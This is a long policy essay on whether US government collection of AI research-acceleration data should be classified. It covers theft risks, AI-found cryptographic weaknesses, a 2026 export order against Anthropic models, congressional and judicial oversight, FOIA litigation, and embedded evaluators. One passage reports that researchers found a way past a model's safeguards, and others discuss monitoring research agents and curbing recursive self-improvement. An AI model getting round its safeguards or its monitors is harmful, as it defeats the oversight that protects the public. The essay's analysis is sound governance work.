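In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation, which means training their own models on American models' answers. The six are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Stan, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). The agencies alleged that the companies wanted to save money and reach the market faster (CNN, 2026, *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*). Two months earlier, former officials had told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies were not keeping pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

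This is good evidence that Chinese companies want American AI, but it doesn't show that anyone has tried to steal a company's internal research measures, because distillation only requires access to a model's answers. A company that wants to save money would gain much more from a description of the leading company's methods than from a figure like 3.1. A foreign government might want the figure, though, to judge how far behind its own companies are.

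### Breaches of ordinary government systems

Hackers linked to the Chinese government have already broken into email at the Commerce Department, which CAISI belongs to. In May and June 2023, they got into the email of the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. They broke into mailboxes at 22 organizations and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). They had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks.

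Microsoft ran the email service. When someone logs in, the service issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. The hackers had obtained a signing key from 2016, which Microsoft had meant to retire in March 2021, and used it to forge tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but because of a flaw in Microsoft's system it worked for government accounts too. The hackers could therefore open almost any account on the service, anywhere in the world. Nine months after discovering the break-in, Microsoft still didn't know how they had got the key.

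The State Department noticed the intrusion because it had paid extra for detailed access logs and had written its own alert to search them. The Commerce Department learned of it from Microsoft a week after the State Department raised the alarm. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and recommended that cloud companies provide adequate logs at no extra charge. A developer that emails its research speed to CAISI therefore relies on the security of the company that runs the email as well as CAISI's own.

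Other federal systems have had security failures more recently. In 2026, hackers spent weeks undetected inside the Homeland Security Information Network, which federal agencies use to share sensitive unclassified information with companies and foreign partners, according to TechRepublic's *DHS Confirms Breach of Homeland Security Information Network* (2026). In 2023, an error in the settings of a Homeland Security data hub let thousands of unauthorized users see restricted intelligence for two months, according to Alger's *Sensitive Intel Exposed* (2025). In May 2026, a letter from the Office of Senator Hassan (2026) cited a report that an administrator at CISA had leaked keys to government cloud accounts through GitHub, a website for sharing code. CISA is one of the three agencies in charge of the testing framework under Executive Order 14409.

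A breach in November 2026 allows a more direct comparison of classified and unclassified systems. Hackers got into a system that the CIA and at least two other intelligence agencies use to analyze public information. They exposed some unclassified data but did not reach classified material, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026). This suggests that keeping classified networks separate protects them fairly well against outside hackers. But the difference is probably smaller than the public record suggests, because officials may keep breaches of classified networks secret or never discover them.

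Classified networks can also fail without an attack. The NSA's internal classified network was down for days that same month, and officials said hackers were not the cause. A delay of a few days would hardly matter for a monthly figure, but it could matter for an urgent warning about a model.

### Leaks from inside

A separate network gives much less protection against the people who are allowed to use it. In 2016 a CIA employee took a collection of the agency's hacking tools, later called Vault 7, and gave it to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes secret documents. Roll Call's *CIA suffered historic data loss from lax cybersecurity, report says* (2020) put the amount taken at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, or 11.6 million to 2.2 billion pages of text.

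The highest estimate is nearly 190 times the lowest because the CIA did not monitor users on the network that held the tools, as Infosecurity Magazine's *CIA Report Slammed Agency’s Security as “Woefully Lax”* explains. The agency learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks announced in March 2017 that it had the tools, according to The Washington Times (2020). The CIA's investigators found that the office responsible had put building cyberweapons ahead of securing its systems.

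Classification limits who may open a file, but an agency still has to record who opens or copies it. Even good records would not protect a headline figure such as "3.1" very well, because anyone who reads it can remember it. Records are much more useful for protecting a 200-page description of how a company's AI agents run experiments, because a thief would have to copy it.

### Does the threat of prison help?

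In February 2026 a federal judge sentenced Peter Williams, a former general manager at an American defense contractor, to 87 months in prison. He had stolen eight components of hacking software meant only for the US government and selected allies, and sold them to a Russian broker for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency. The theft cost the contractor $35 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

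The threat of prison did not stop Williams, who kept stealing for three years and signed several contracts with the broker. One case can't show how many other people the threat has deterred. But Williams pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets, which is a crime whether or not the material is classified. An employee who sold an AI company's research methods could face the same charge today.

Classification would do more to deter government staff from leaking a company's data, since the maximum prison sentence they face under the Trade Secrets Act is one year. It would do little to deter hackers working abroad for a foreign government, because American police can rarely arrest them.

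### Would companies share more?

The law already protects figures that a company volunteers in confidence, as the earlier example of the email to CAISI showed. Classification would therefore give companies only a little more reassurance that the government won't publish their data.

Anthropic's dealings with METR also suggest that companies can share a great deal without classification, as long as they can redact what gets published. But Anthropic chose to give METR access, and it might be more cautious with an agency that could pass the data to the Commerce Department's export-control officials.

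Classification could make some companies share less, because a developer that sent its figures to CAISI might get back a classified assessment that its own managers couldn't read. No developer appears to have said publicly that it would share acceleration data only if the government classified it, so the effect on sharing is mostly guesswork.

### The costs of a classified collection

A government database would put several rivals' secrets in one place. A spy who now has to break into five companies to compare five developers would need only one break-in or one disloyal official. Similarly, a single key gave access to email accounts at 22 organizations in 2023. An unclassified database would have the same weakness and be less well protected. But officials who trust a classified system may ask companies for more detail than they would risk keeping in an unclassified one, which would make the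 database more valuable to steal.

Classification may also keep findings from the people who could act on them. Suppose analysts compare the five companies and notice that one company's research sped up sharply just after its AI agents began choosing their own experiments, while its monitoring of those agents stayed the same. The engineer who could improve the monitoring might be a Canadian citizen with no clearance. If the comparison is classified, the engineer can't read it, and the company's cleared staff can't explain why the work is urgent.

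Officials can sometimes write a less secret version, as the NNSA did when it gave Anthropic a list of warning signs for nuclear questions. That works when the advice is useful without the evidence behind it. For example, the engineer could follow an instruction to record every experiment an agent starts without knowing how the other four companies compared. But someone with a clearance has to recognize that the engineer needs the advice, and then get permission to give it.

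Government agencies might also use what they learn for their own purposes. An NSA analyst who read how a company's agents design experiments could use the same methods to develop hacking tools faster. Some people would think this was good for the country, but a company that shared its methods for a safety review might not have agreed to this use. If the NSA's project was classified, the company might never find out.

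### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first and consulted it on "what to disclose and when", according to the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on December 5.

The public had learned three days earlier that something was wrong. On December 2, the NSA urged the operators of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the notice, which mentioned recent discoveries by AI companies. Eight large technology companies backed the advice. The joint statement then confirmed that the weaknesses existed and that the post-quantum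 standards did not share them, but the companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

Withholding the methods makes sense because an attacker could use them, while a bank can replace its old cryptography without knowing how the attack works. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet security company Cloudflare, had been briefed on the findings and wrote that he couldn't share all the details. He told people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two of the most common kinds of cryptography. That was enough for them to start work, although attackers probably also learned from it where to look.

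The partial disclosure caused some confusion. On the day the NSA issued its urgent notice, it also joined a statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the problem was and that the price of bitcoin plunged. It also quotes an official's assurance that "people don't need to hoard food".

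Outsiders also can't check the December findings, so they have to rely on the companies and on officials, including British ones who confirmed that the discovery was real. They could check the attack that Anthropic described in July in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, which was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that no system in use depended on. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that an attack of this kind is very easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys.

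The joint statement does not mention classification. The companies wrote that they themselves had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. The government may well have classified its own copy, but keeping the methods from the public could have worked without that.

The case is also mildly reassuring about how the government uses what it learns. The NSA warned people to replace the vulnerable systems when it could have kept quiet and used the weaknesses to read foreign messages. But because the companies withheld the dates, outsiders can't tell how long the agency knew before giving the warning.

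### Methods and measures

Some acceleration data resemble the withheld attack methods. A company might record the instructions it gives to agents that run experiments, or the details of a technique that makes training cheaper. A rival that obtained these records could copy them and speed up its own research within weeks, but most of the public would learn little from them.

Publishing a headline measure is more like announcing that the weaknesses exist. A rival that reads "3.1" learns roughly how far ahead the company is, but not how to catch up. Legislators, investors and other governments learn how quickly AI is changing AI research, which they can't easily find out any other way.

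| Data | Main use to a rival | Main use to the public | Closest match in the cryptography case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for agents that run experiments | Copying them | Very little | Attack methods, which the companies withheld |
| Details of a new training technique | Copying it | Very little | Attack methods, which the companies withheld |
| What is currently slowing the company's research | Choosing which problems to work on | Judging whether the acceleration will last | Names of the affected algorithms, which the companies withheld |
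| Overall speed-up of research | Judging how far behind it is | Judging how fast AI research is changing | Existence of the weaknesses, which the companies confirmed |
| Share of research computing that AI agents direct | Judging how much automation is possible | Judging how much people still control | Existence of the weaknesses, which the companies confirmed |

Published measures can reveal something about the methods behind them. If a company published its speed-up separately for each of 20 research tools, competitors could see which tools were worth copying. Even with a single overall number, a rival that had given up on automating its experiments might try again after learning that another company had tripled its speed, though it would still have to do most of the work itself.

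The comparison with cryptography also becomes weaker over time. Keeping the weaknesses secret gives people time to replace the vulnerable systems, which Anthropic and OpenAI plan to do by mid-2027, and secrecy matters much less once everyone has finished. A leaked research method has no equivalent fix. Keeping such a method secret preserves the company's lead, which benefits the public only if the company or the government uses the extra time well, for example to improve safeguards.

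The case for classification is therefore much stronger for detailed methods than for headline measures. But an agency that wants to know whether AI research is becoming hard to control mostly needs the measures. It could avoid part of the security problem by not collecting the methods, although that would make it harder to check that the measures were right.

### Could publishing the measures start a race?

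Publishing a headline figure could still do harm by changing how competitors behave. Suppose a company whose researchers work twice as fast with AI as without it believes it is level with the leader, and then reads that the leader's researchers work three times as fast. Its managers might cut six weeks of safety testing to catch up. A foreign government might react to the same figure by giving its own companies more computing power or ordering its spies to steal the leader's methods.

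This is a serious argument, but the effect of publishing the figure depends on what competitors already believed. If the company had feared that the leader was working five times as fast, the published figure would be a relief. AI companies already talk publicly about how much AI speeds up their work, and their staff change jobs and exchange rumors, so competitors would still guess if the official figure were secret. They might well guess too high, because companies have commercial reasons to exaggerate.

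Secrecy can also alarm people. In the week before the joint statement, there were rumors that AI models were close to solving P versus NP, a mathematical problem with large implications for encryption. The companies and the government coordinated their statements to calm people.

The danger of a race is greatest when the true acceleration figure is much higher than rivals expect and easy to act on. A sudden jump from 3 to 9 might create this danger, since it could persuade a foreign government that it had only months to respond. Officials would have a real security reason to delay publishing such a figure, but it is also the one other governments would most need to see to agree to slow down.

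## Who can check decisions made on classified evidence?

Suppose officials learned that a company's research speed had jumped from 3 to 9, classified the figure, and pressed the company to delay its next model. They might well be right, but anyone checking their decision would need to see the figure and be able to make the officials answer questions about it.

Congress, the courts, government watchdogs, whistleblowers and reporters each have some of this access or power. No agency is known to have acted on an acceleration figure, so the best evidence of how the checks work comes from two disputes in 2026, one over the Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic and the other over the unpublished August framework.

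### The June 12 letter

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. A person close to the company said the government had helped test the model and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company that it needed a license before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or the more powerful Mythos 5. The company had less than 90 minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to tell which users were foreign.

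Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown: a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might help foreign military intelligence. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, this regulation covers users from a short list of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but Lutnick's restriction also applied to Canadians and Belgians. He did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

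Officials seem to have been worried about something more specific. Sy and Hudgins report in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told the White House that researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Lutnick left this out of the letter. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence, about a technique that essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The company had seen a report that it believed was behind the order, and found that other public models could do the same things.

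Many cybersecurity experts who saw the report agreed with Anthropic, a Wall Street Journal reporter told Sy. The administration said Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Outsiders can't easily judge between these accounts because officials did not publish their evidence.

On June 26, Lutnick let organizations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He withdrew the controls entirely on June 30, 18 days after imposing them. By then, Anthropic had prepared new filters that blocked more cyber tasks, along with some routine coding and debugging. It had also agreed to detect and deal with security problems proactively, according to a letter from Lutnick that DW described. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude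 Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

None of this shows that the decision rested on classified evidence. Amazon is a private company, and officials could keep its findings from the public simply by not publishing them. The letter does not appear to have been classified, which is why Anthropic could describe it to customers the same day. If the order had been classified, Anthropic might have had to withdraw two models without being able to say why.

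### Congress

On June 18, House Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin asked Lutnick to explain his legal authority, the technical evaluations and the review process (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). Lutnick had no legal duty to answer, because individual members can only request information, as Senator Budd did about CAISI's reports. A committee can issue a subpoena, but that normally needs the support of the majority party, which in 2026 was also the president's party.

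Export-control law gives Congress more access to information than this. Under the 2018 Act, the Commerce Department must give a committee with jurisdiction the information it has obtained under the Act if the chair or the most senior minority member asks. The minority party can therefore demand license applications without winning a vote. It is less clear whether this right covers the department's own legal reasoning, which the four members most wanted.

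At a House Foreign Affairs Committee budget hearing in July, members questioned Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security. He said there had been no interagency review of the controls on Anthropic's models and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). So the NSA and CAISI, which know much more about AI models than the bureau does, may have had no formal chance to object. This appears to be the only public hearing of 2026 at which a responsible official had to answer questions about the letter.

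The Foreign Affairs Committee oversees export controls, so it could ask about the letter. Other committees are responsible for questions about CAISI or the NSA's secret threshold.

| Part of the arrangement | Main House committees | Main Senate committees |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI and NIST | Science, Space, and Technology | Commerce, Science, and Transportation |
| Export controls | Foreign Affairs | Banking |
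| The NSA | Intelligence; Armed Services | Intelligence; Armed Services |
| CISA | Homeland Security | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs |
| The Treasury | Financial Services; Ways and Means | Finance; Banking |
| The Director of National Intelligence | Intelligence | Intelligence |

No committee in the table oversees the whole arrangement. The Science Committee could ask CAISI's acting head whether the center disagrees with the NSA about a model, but it would have trouble getting the NSA's side. The intelligence committees could get that, usually in closed session, but they don't oversee CAISI. The appropriations committees fund all of these agencies and could demand a report from each as a condition of next year's money. But they work through separate subcommittees, which would have to coordinate.

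Members of Congress can read classified information without a clearance because they are elected. Their staff need clearances, and few people have both a high-level clearance and a good understanding of AI research. A senator who learned in a secure room that research speed had jumped to 9 would benefit greatly from having an adviser there who knew to ask whether the company had counted computing time or only staff time.

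The president must also keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities. Testing an American company's model may or may not count as an intelligence activity, even when the NSA does it. If officials decided it did not, the committees would hear about a test only if they asked or an official chose to tell them.

A committee that found something wrong would then have to decide what it could say in public. The House Intelligence Committee can vote to release classified information. The president has five days to object, and the full House can overrule an objection. The committee used this procedure in 2018 to release a memo about surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser, but Trump supported its release. Publishing something against a president's wishes would be much harder.

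In *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, described Congress as "missing in action." This was a little harsh even in June, since members were already drafting bills. But the Brennan Center is right that only Congress can create and fund an independent authority to test models, and Congress has not done so.

### Inspectors general and the GAO

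Inspectors general monitor government departments from within. They can read a department's records, including classified ones if they have the right clearances, and subpoena documents from companies. The Commerce Department's inspector general could therefore ask for Lutnick's file on Fable 5 and Amazon's report. An inspector general can report on a decision to the department's head and to Congress, but can't reverse it.

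The secretaries of Defense, the Treasury and Homeland Security can each stop their own inspector general from investigating certain sensitive matters, including some that affect national security, though Congress must be told. These three departments are in charge of the August framework. The Commerce Secretary has no such power, so the June letter is easier to investigate than the framework.

Inspectors general also have less job security than before. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Defense Department's. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

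The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, is better suited to an arrangement that involves several departments. Its auditors have clearances and could interview staff at CAISI, the Treasury and CISA to check whether all three understood the framework the same way. The GAO can sue an agency that withholds records, but not over records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence, and intelligence agencies have long resisted its audits. It also has no general right to the records of a company that merely volunteers for a test.

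Both kinds of review are slow. A GAO audit often takes a year or more, by which time a frontier model may be obsolete. An audit could still find that officials had treated two companies differently, but it would come too late to help the company they had treated worse.

### Could Anthropic have gone to court?

Congress exempted decisions under the 2018 Act from the ordinary law that lets people challenge federal agencies in court. Anthropic could still have argued that Lutnick had exceeded his powers or violated the Constitution. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) considered the government's legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. The Harvard Law Review essay suggested Anthropic could defend itself by arguing that the export rules don't apply to some software that is already widely available.

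No judge ruled on any of this because Anthropic negotiated instead. A company that has just lost its two best products has a strong reason to accept new conditions if doing so brings the products back within weeks, even if it expects to win in court a year later. Judges may therefore rarely hear the cases where government pressure is strongest.

Judges sometimes reject security claims. The Defense Department labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms limiting the use of Claude for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In April, an appeals court declined to suspend the label while the case went on, but did not rule that the label was lawful. By mid-June, a federal judge had concluded that the label was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to the Brennan Center. In August, a district judge ruled that the government's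 actions against the company were "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026).

That dispute was unusually public, and the two sides had argued for months over the contract's terms. If the government had relied on a classified finding about Claude, the judge could have read it in private, but Anthropic's lawyers might not have been able to see or answer it. Judges also tend to defer to officials on what would harm national security.

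### The suit over the August framework

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, requested the August framework under FOIA on August 7. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that it sued on September 1. The defendants are the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Commerce Department and the Treasury. The NSA is not a defendant, perhaps for tactical reasons, since a law specific to the NSA lets it withhold information about its activities. Even a complete victory would therefore not require the NSA to release its files on the threshold.

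In its complaint, Protect Democracy called the arrangement a "secret de facto regulatory regime" (quoted in Law360, *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*). More than two dozen organizations from the left and right also asked the White House to publish the text of its AI framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

The science office answered first, in mid-September, with 132 pages that were almost entirely blacked out. Gary Marcus, a writer and AI critic who was given a copy, could learn little from it except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions (Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

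Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework, the list of trusted partners, the legal authority for the arrangement, and the terms on which AI companies join GOLD EAGLE, a government clearinghouse for dealing with software flaws. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

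On October 30 the government sent a letter and an index of 30 records on its AI pre-release review framework, but withheld all 60 pages of the records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), from a small news site, gives the fullest account of them. The framework is seven pages long and dated July 31. A seven-page draft executive order from May 24 is the only record the government offered on its legal authority. The other 46 pages are 28 messages to AI labs, dated June 25 to September 17, that identify partners cleared for early access to a model. The index lists no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

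The government claimed three exemptions for the framework. One of them, exemption 1, covers only properly classified information, so officials are now saying that at least part of the framework is classified. The letter refers to "grave damage to national security", which matches neither the "serious" damage that defines Secret nor the "exceptionally grave" damage that defines Top Secret, so it is unclear which level they chose.

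The government also relied on exemption 3, citing the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects information about cyber threats that companies share with the government. The law could cover a flaw that a developer reported, but it is hard to see how it covers rules that officials wrote themselves.

Exemption 5 protects officials' internal deliberations, their lawyers' advice and the president's communications. Agencies usually can't use the protection for deliberations to withhold a policy they have adopted, and the White House has said it finished the framework by August 1. The government has a stronger claim under the protection for the president's communications because it can cover final documents. But in 2013 a federal judge rejected that claim for an unclassified directive on foreign aid that the Obama White House had circulated widely among agencies.

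For the 28 messages, the government has a good argument under exemption 4. It says the partners' names come from confidential customer lists, which companies do normally keep private. Its claim that the messages are also classified is odder, because officials are not allowed to send classified information by ordinary email to people without clearances. They may have used a secure system or classified the contents afterward, or the claim may be too broad.

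The judge can read all 60 pages in private and order the release of any part that is not exempt. The government says no part can reasonably be separated from the rest. That is hard to believe of the framework, whose seven pages on how to run the process almost certainly repeat something from the published order, such as the 30-day limit. But a judge who defers to officials on national security might release only what the order already made public.

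Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by November 6. Twelve weeks after its request, Protect Democracy had at least learned the main document's title and length, and why officials say they can't release it. Most people who use FOIA wait longer and learn less. The backlog of requests reached a record in fiscal year 2025, and a simple request to the Education Department took 171 days on average, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*.

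### Asking for declassification

Anyone can also ask an agency to review whether a document still needs to be classified. If the agency refuses, the requester can appeal to a panel of officials from several agencies, which can overrule it. The requester doesn't need a lawyer, and the panel's members can read the document itself instead of relying on a description.

This would not help Protect Democracy now because the procedure excludes information that is the subject of pending litigation. It also excludes material written by the president's staff. Even when a review succeeds, the agency can still withhold trade secrets and other legally protected material. It could therefore release a declassified table of five companies' research speeds with every number removed.

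### Whistleblowers and reporters

An NSA employee who thought the agency had hidden an alarming test result could report it to an inspector general. If the inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, the agency's leaders would have to pass it to the intelligence committees within a week. The employee could also go to the committees directly, but would first have to tell the agency and follow its instructions for doing so securely. The law does not protect an employee who gives classified information to a newspaper.

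Secret rules make it harder to know what counts as wrongdoing. If a CAISI scientist saw officials give one company two weeks to fix a flaw and another company two months, the scientist might not know whether the framework allowed this. People at the companies have the same difficulty. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act protects some employees of large developers who report catastrophic dangers, but it does not let them disclose classified information.

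Most of what the public knows about the June letter comes from reporters, even though they can't compel anyone to do anything. Reuters saw the original letter, and Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026) cites the Reuters account in explaining that officials feared the models could reach Chinese or Russian intelligence services. Axios saw the letter that partly lifted the controls. Congress and the courts had produced much less information by the time the dispute ended.

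Reporters depended on people willing to show them the letters. Sources have more to lose if a document is classified, and they may show only the parts that suit them. Sources seem to have been less selective with the letters than with the tests, since nobody has produced a full account of the government's evaluation of Fable 5.

### Is this a licensing system?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, thinks the framework is a "de facto AI model licensing system" that the administration has not admitted creating. His article *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published in Lawfare, a publication on national-security law, also asks which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

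Conner makes the full argument in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that the government sets the standards, decides who gets early access and, in effect, decides when a company may release a model, though he accepts that no single step amounts to licensing. He also argues that other companies, having seen what happened to Anthropic, can't treat the government's requests as optional. He worries most about abuse, such as officials secretly approving the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, as a trusted partner before an election.

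The administration denies the charge. A White House official told CNBC that the administration doesn't provide approvals for private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The administration can also cite Executive Order 14409's bar on mandatory licensing.

Conner's argument is the stronger one for the events of June. Lutnick required a license for Anthropic's models, and when he lifted the controls he wrote that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The 28 messages to AI labs, which continue until September 17, also support Conner's argument. If Bot Mutiny describes the index correctly, officials were still clearing customers for early access more than six weeks after they finished the voluntary framework.

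It is less certain that a company now needs permission to release a model to the public. No company is known to have suffered for declining the framework's tests. The messages are about early access, and the companies themselves apparently proposed the customers. Conner also concedes that another administration might have acted against Mythos, and that presidents may need a temporary power to restrict a dangerous model. He wants Congress to grant this power openly, with mandatory disclosure and judicial review.

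Protect Democracy says officials set up the process "without any legislation or legal authority of any kind". This objection is persuasive only if the process is in fact compulsory, because a president needs no statute to ask companies for voluntary help. In *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) makes the more careful argument that the order relies on broad executive discretion and avoids ordinary rulemaking.

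The Brennan Center is more concerned about whether the government can do the job. It says CISA has lost a third of its staff and the Treasury lacks the expertise to lead. It also asks what happens if the 30 days end while officials and the developer still disagree. Under a voluntary system, the developer could presumably go ahead, but it would know that the Commerce Department might stop it on "vaguely specified national security concerns". The framework may well cover this, which is a good reason to publish that part of it.

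### Which parts need to be secret?

The best argument for the administration is that published thresholds would guide attackers. No official appears to have argued this publicly in detail, though the October letter's claim of damage to national security presumably rests on similar reasoning. The argument is much stronger for some parts of the process than others.

The case for secrecy is strongest for test questions, which can expose unfixed flaws and lose their value once developers have seen them. Legislators and the public need to know that a competent person from outside the agency has looked at the questions, but they rarely need to see the questions themselves.

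A threshold may mean nothing without the test. If the NSA announced that a model was covered once it solved 70 percent of a set of secret tasks, a criminal would learn almost nothing about how to attack a bank. A developer might try to keep its model just below 70 percent, but that would be hard to do accurately without seeing the tasks. A detailed description of the abilities that alarm the NSA would be more useful to an attacker, so officials have a reasonable case for keeping that description secret.

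Hiding the threshold completely also makes favoritism easier. Officials could raise it for one company and lower it for another without either company knowing. One of the few public descriptions of the threshold comes from David Sacks, a former White House adviser. In a post on X quoted by Global Government Forum, he wrote that the government would review only models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities". If a former adviser can safely publish that description, the NSA probably could too.

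The case for keeping results secret depends on timing. Officials had good reason not to describe the Fable 5 technique while it still worked. But Anthropic had a new filter ready within three weeks, and in July CAISI published hacking scores for the company's earlier Mythos Preview model. It is hard to see what an attacker would gain now from learning why the Commerce Department withdrew the controls.

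Secrecy is hardest to justify for the rules of the process, such as who decides, how long they have, what happens when agencies disagree and how a company can object. Knowing that a developer has ten days to appeal, for example, would help attackers very little. But engineers without clearances can't follow rules they aren't allowed to read. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called it "egregious" to classify the details of a "voluntary" system when most of the labs' staff have no clearances.

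## Can acceleration data be both protected and overseen?

Several people and organizations have proposed ways for outsiders to check sensitive AI work without making all of it public. Most concern dangerous models rather than the speed of AI research, but parts of them would also work for acceleration data.

### Assessors for the NSA

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists argued in October 2026 that this leaves nobody with the right expertise to catch the agency's mistakes. It wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centers as outside assessors. Universities and other private organizations run these centers for government sponsors. The candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and centers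 run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses.

The centers already have secure buildings and have worked on AI and cybersecurity for the same agencies. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. A center might, for example, rerun the NSA's benchmark and report that half the tasks had become so easy that they no longer separated strong models from weak ones. Cleared officials would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, where outside assessors examine cloud services before agencies use them.

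This design would make the assessors independent of the companies but not of the government. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and already has contracts with them. A center that embarrassed the NSA might worry about losing its next contract. Congress could reduce this problem by requiring the centers to send their findings to it and the NSA at the same time.

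The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, after consulting the directors of the NSA and CISA. The criteria would depend on what an organization does, so an electricity company could check whether it qualified. Published criteria would also make it harder for officials to favor one party's committee over the other's, the abuse Conner fears.

### Who picks the auditor?

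The six companies that signed the September accord agreed to hire outside auditors, but an auditor has a reason to be lenient with the company that hired it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditing firms, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign the auditors. Because companies would not choose their auditors, the auditors would have less to lose by writing a harsh report.

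The Federation prefers private auditors under federal oversight partly because it expects recent Supreme Court decisions to weaken the independence of federal agencies. But the clearinghouse would also be federal, so a president might influence which firms it accredited. CAISI staff have been asked to report informally to the White House. According to ABC News, critics similarly worry that officials could alter or mute CAISI's findings, while others think closeness to the president could bring it more money.

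Another weakness is that the fee is optional, so the companies with the most to hide could stay out. Anthropic has suggested a compulsory version for large developers. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a plan to rate and assign evaluators so that companies can't choose the most lenient one. Developers would also have to publish a risk report at least every six months.

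### Evaluators inside the companies

An auditor who visits once or twice a year could easily miss a sudden change in research speed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that evaluators work inside AI companies with roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this in September, when Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities.

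His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlined legislation that would include embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and auditing, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Under this limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. An embedded evaluator could check the company's logs to see when staff and agents had started using the model, but an outside tester who first saw it shortly before its release could not.

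Amodei has also been more explicit than most about automated research. In June he wanted mandatory testing to cover it alongside cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

Without a law, companies can decide for themselves what "embedded" means. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16, including METR and Apollo Research. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) called the assessors credible partners but said the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

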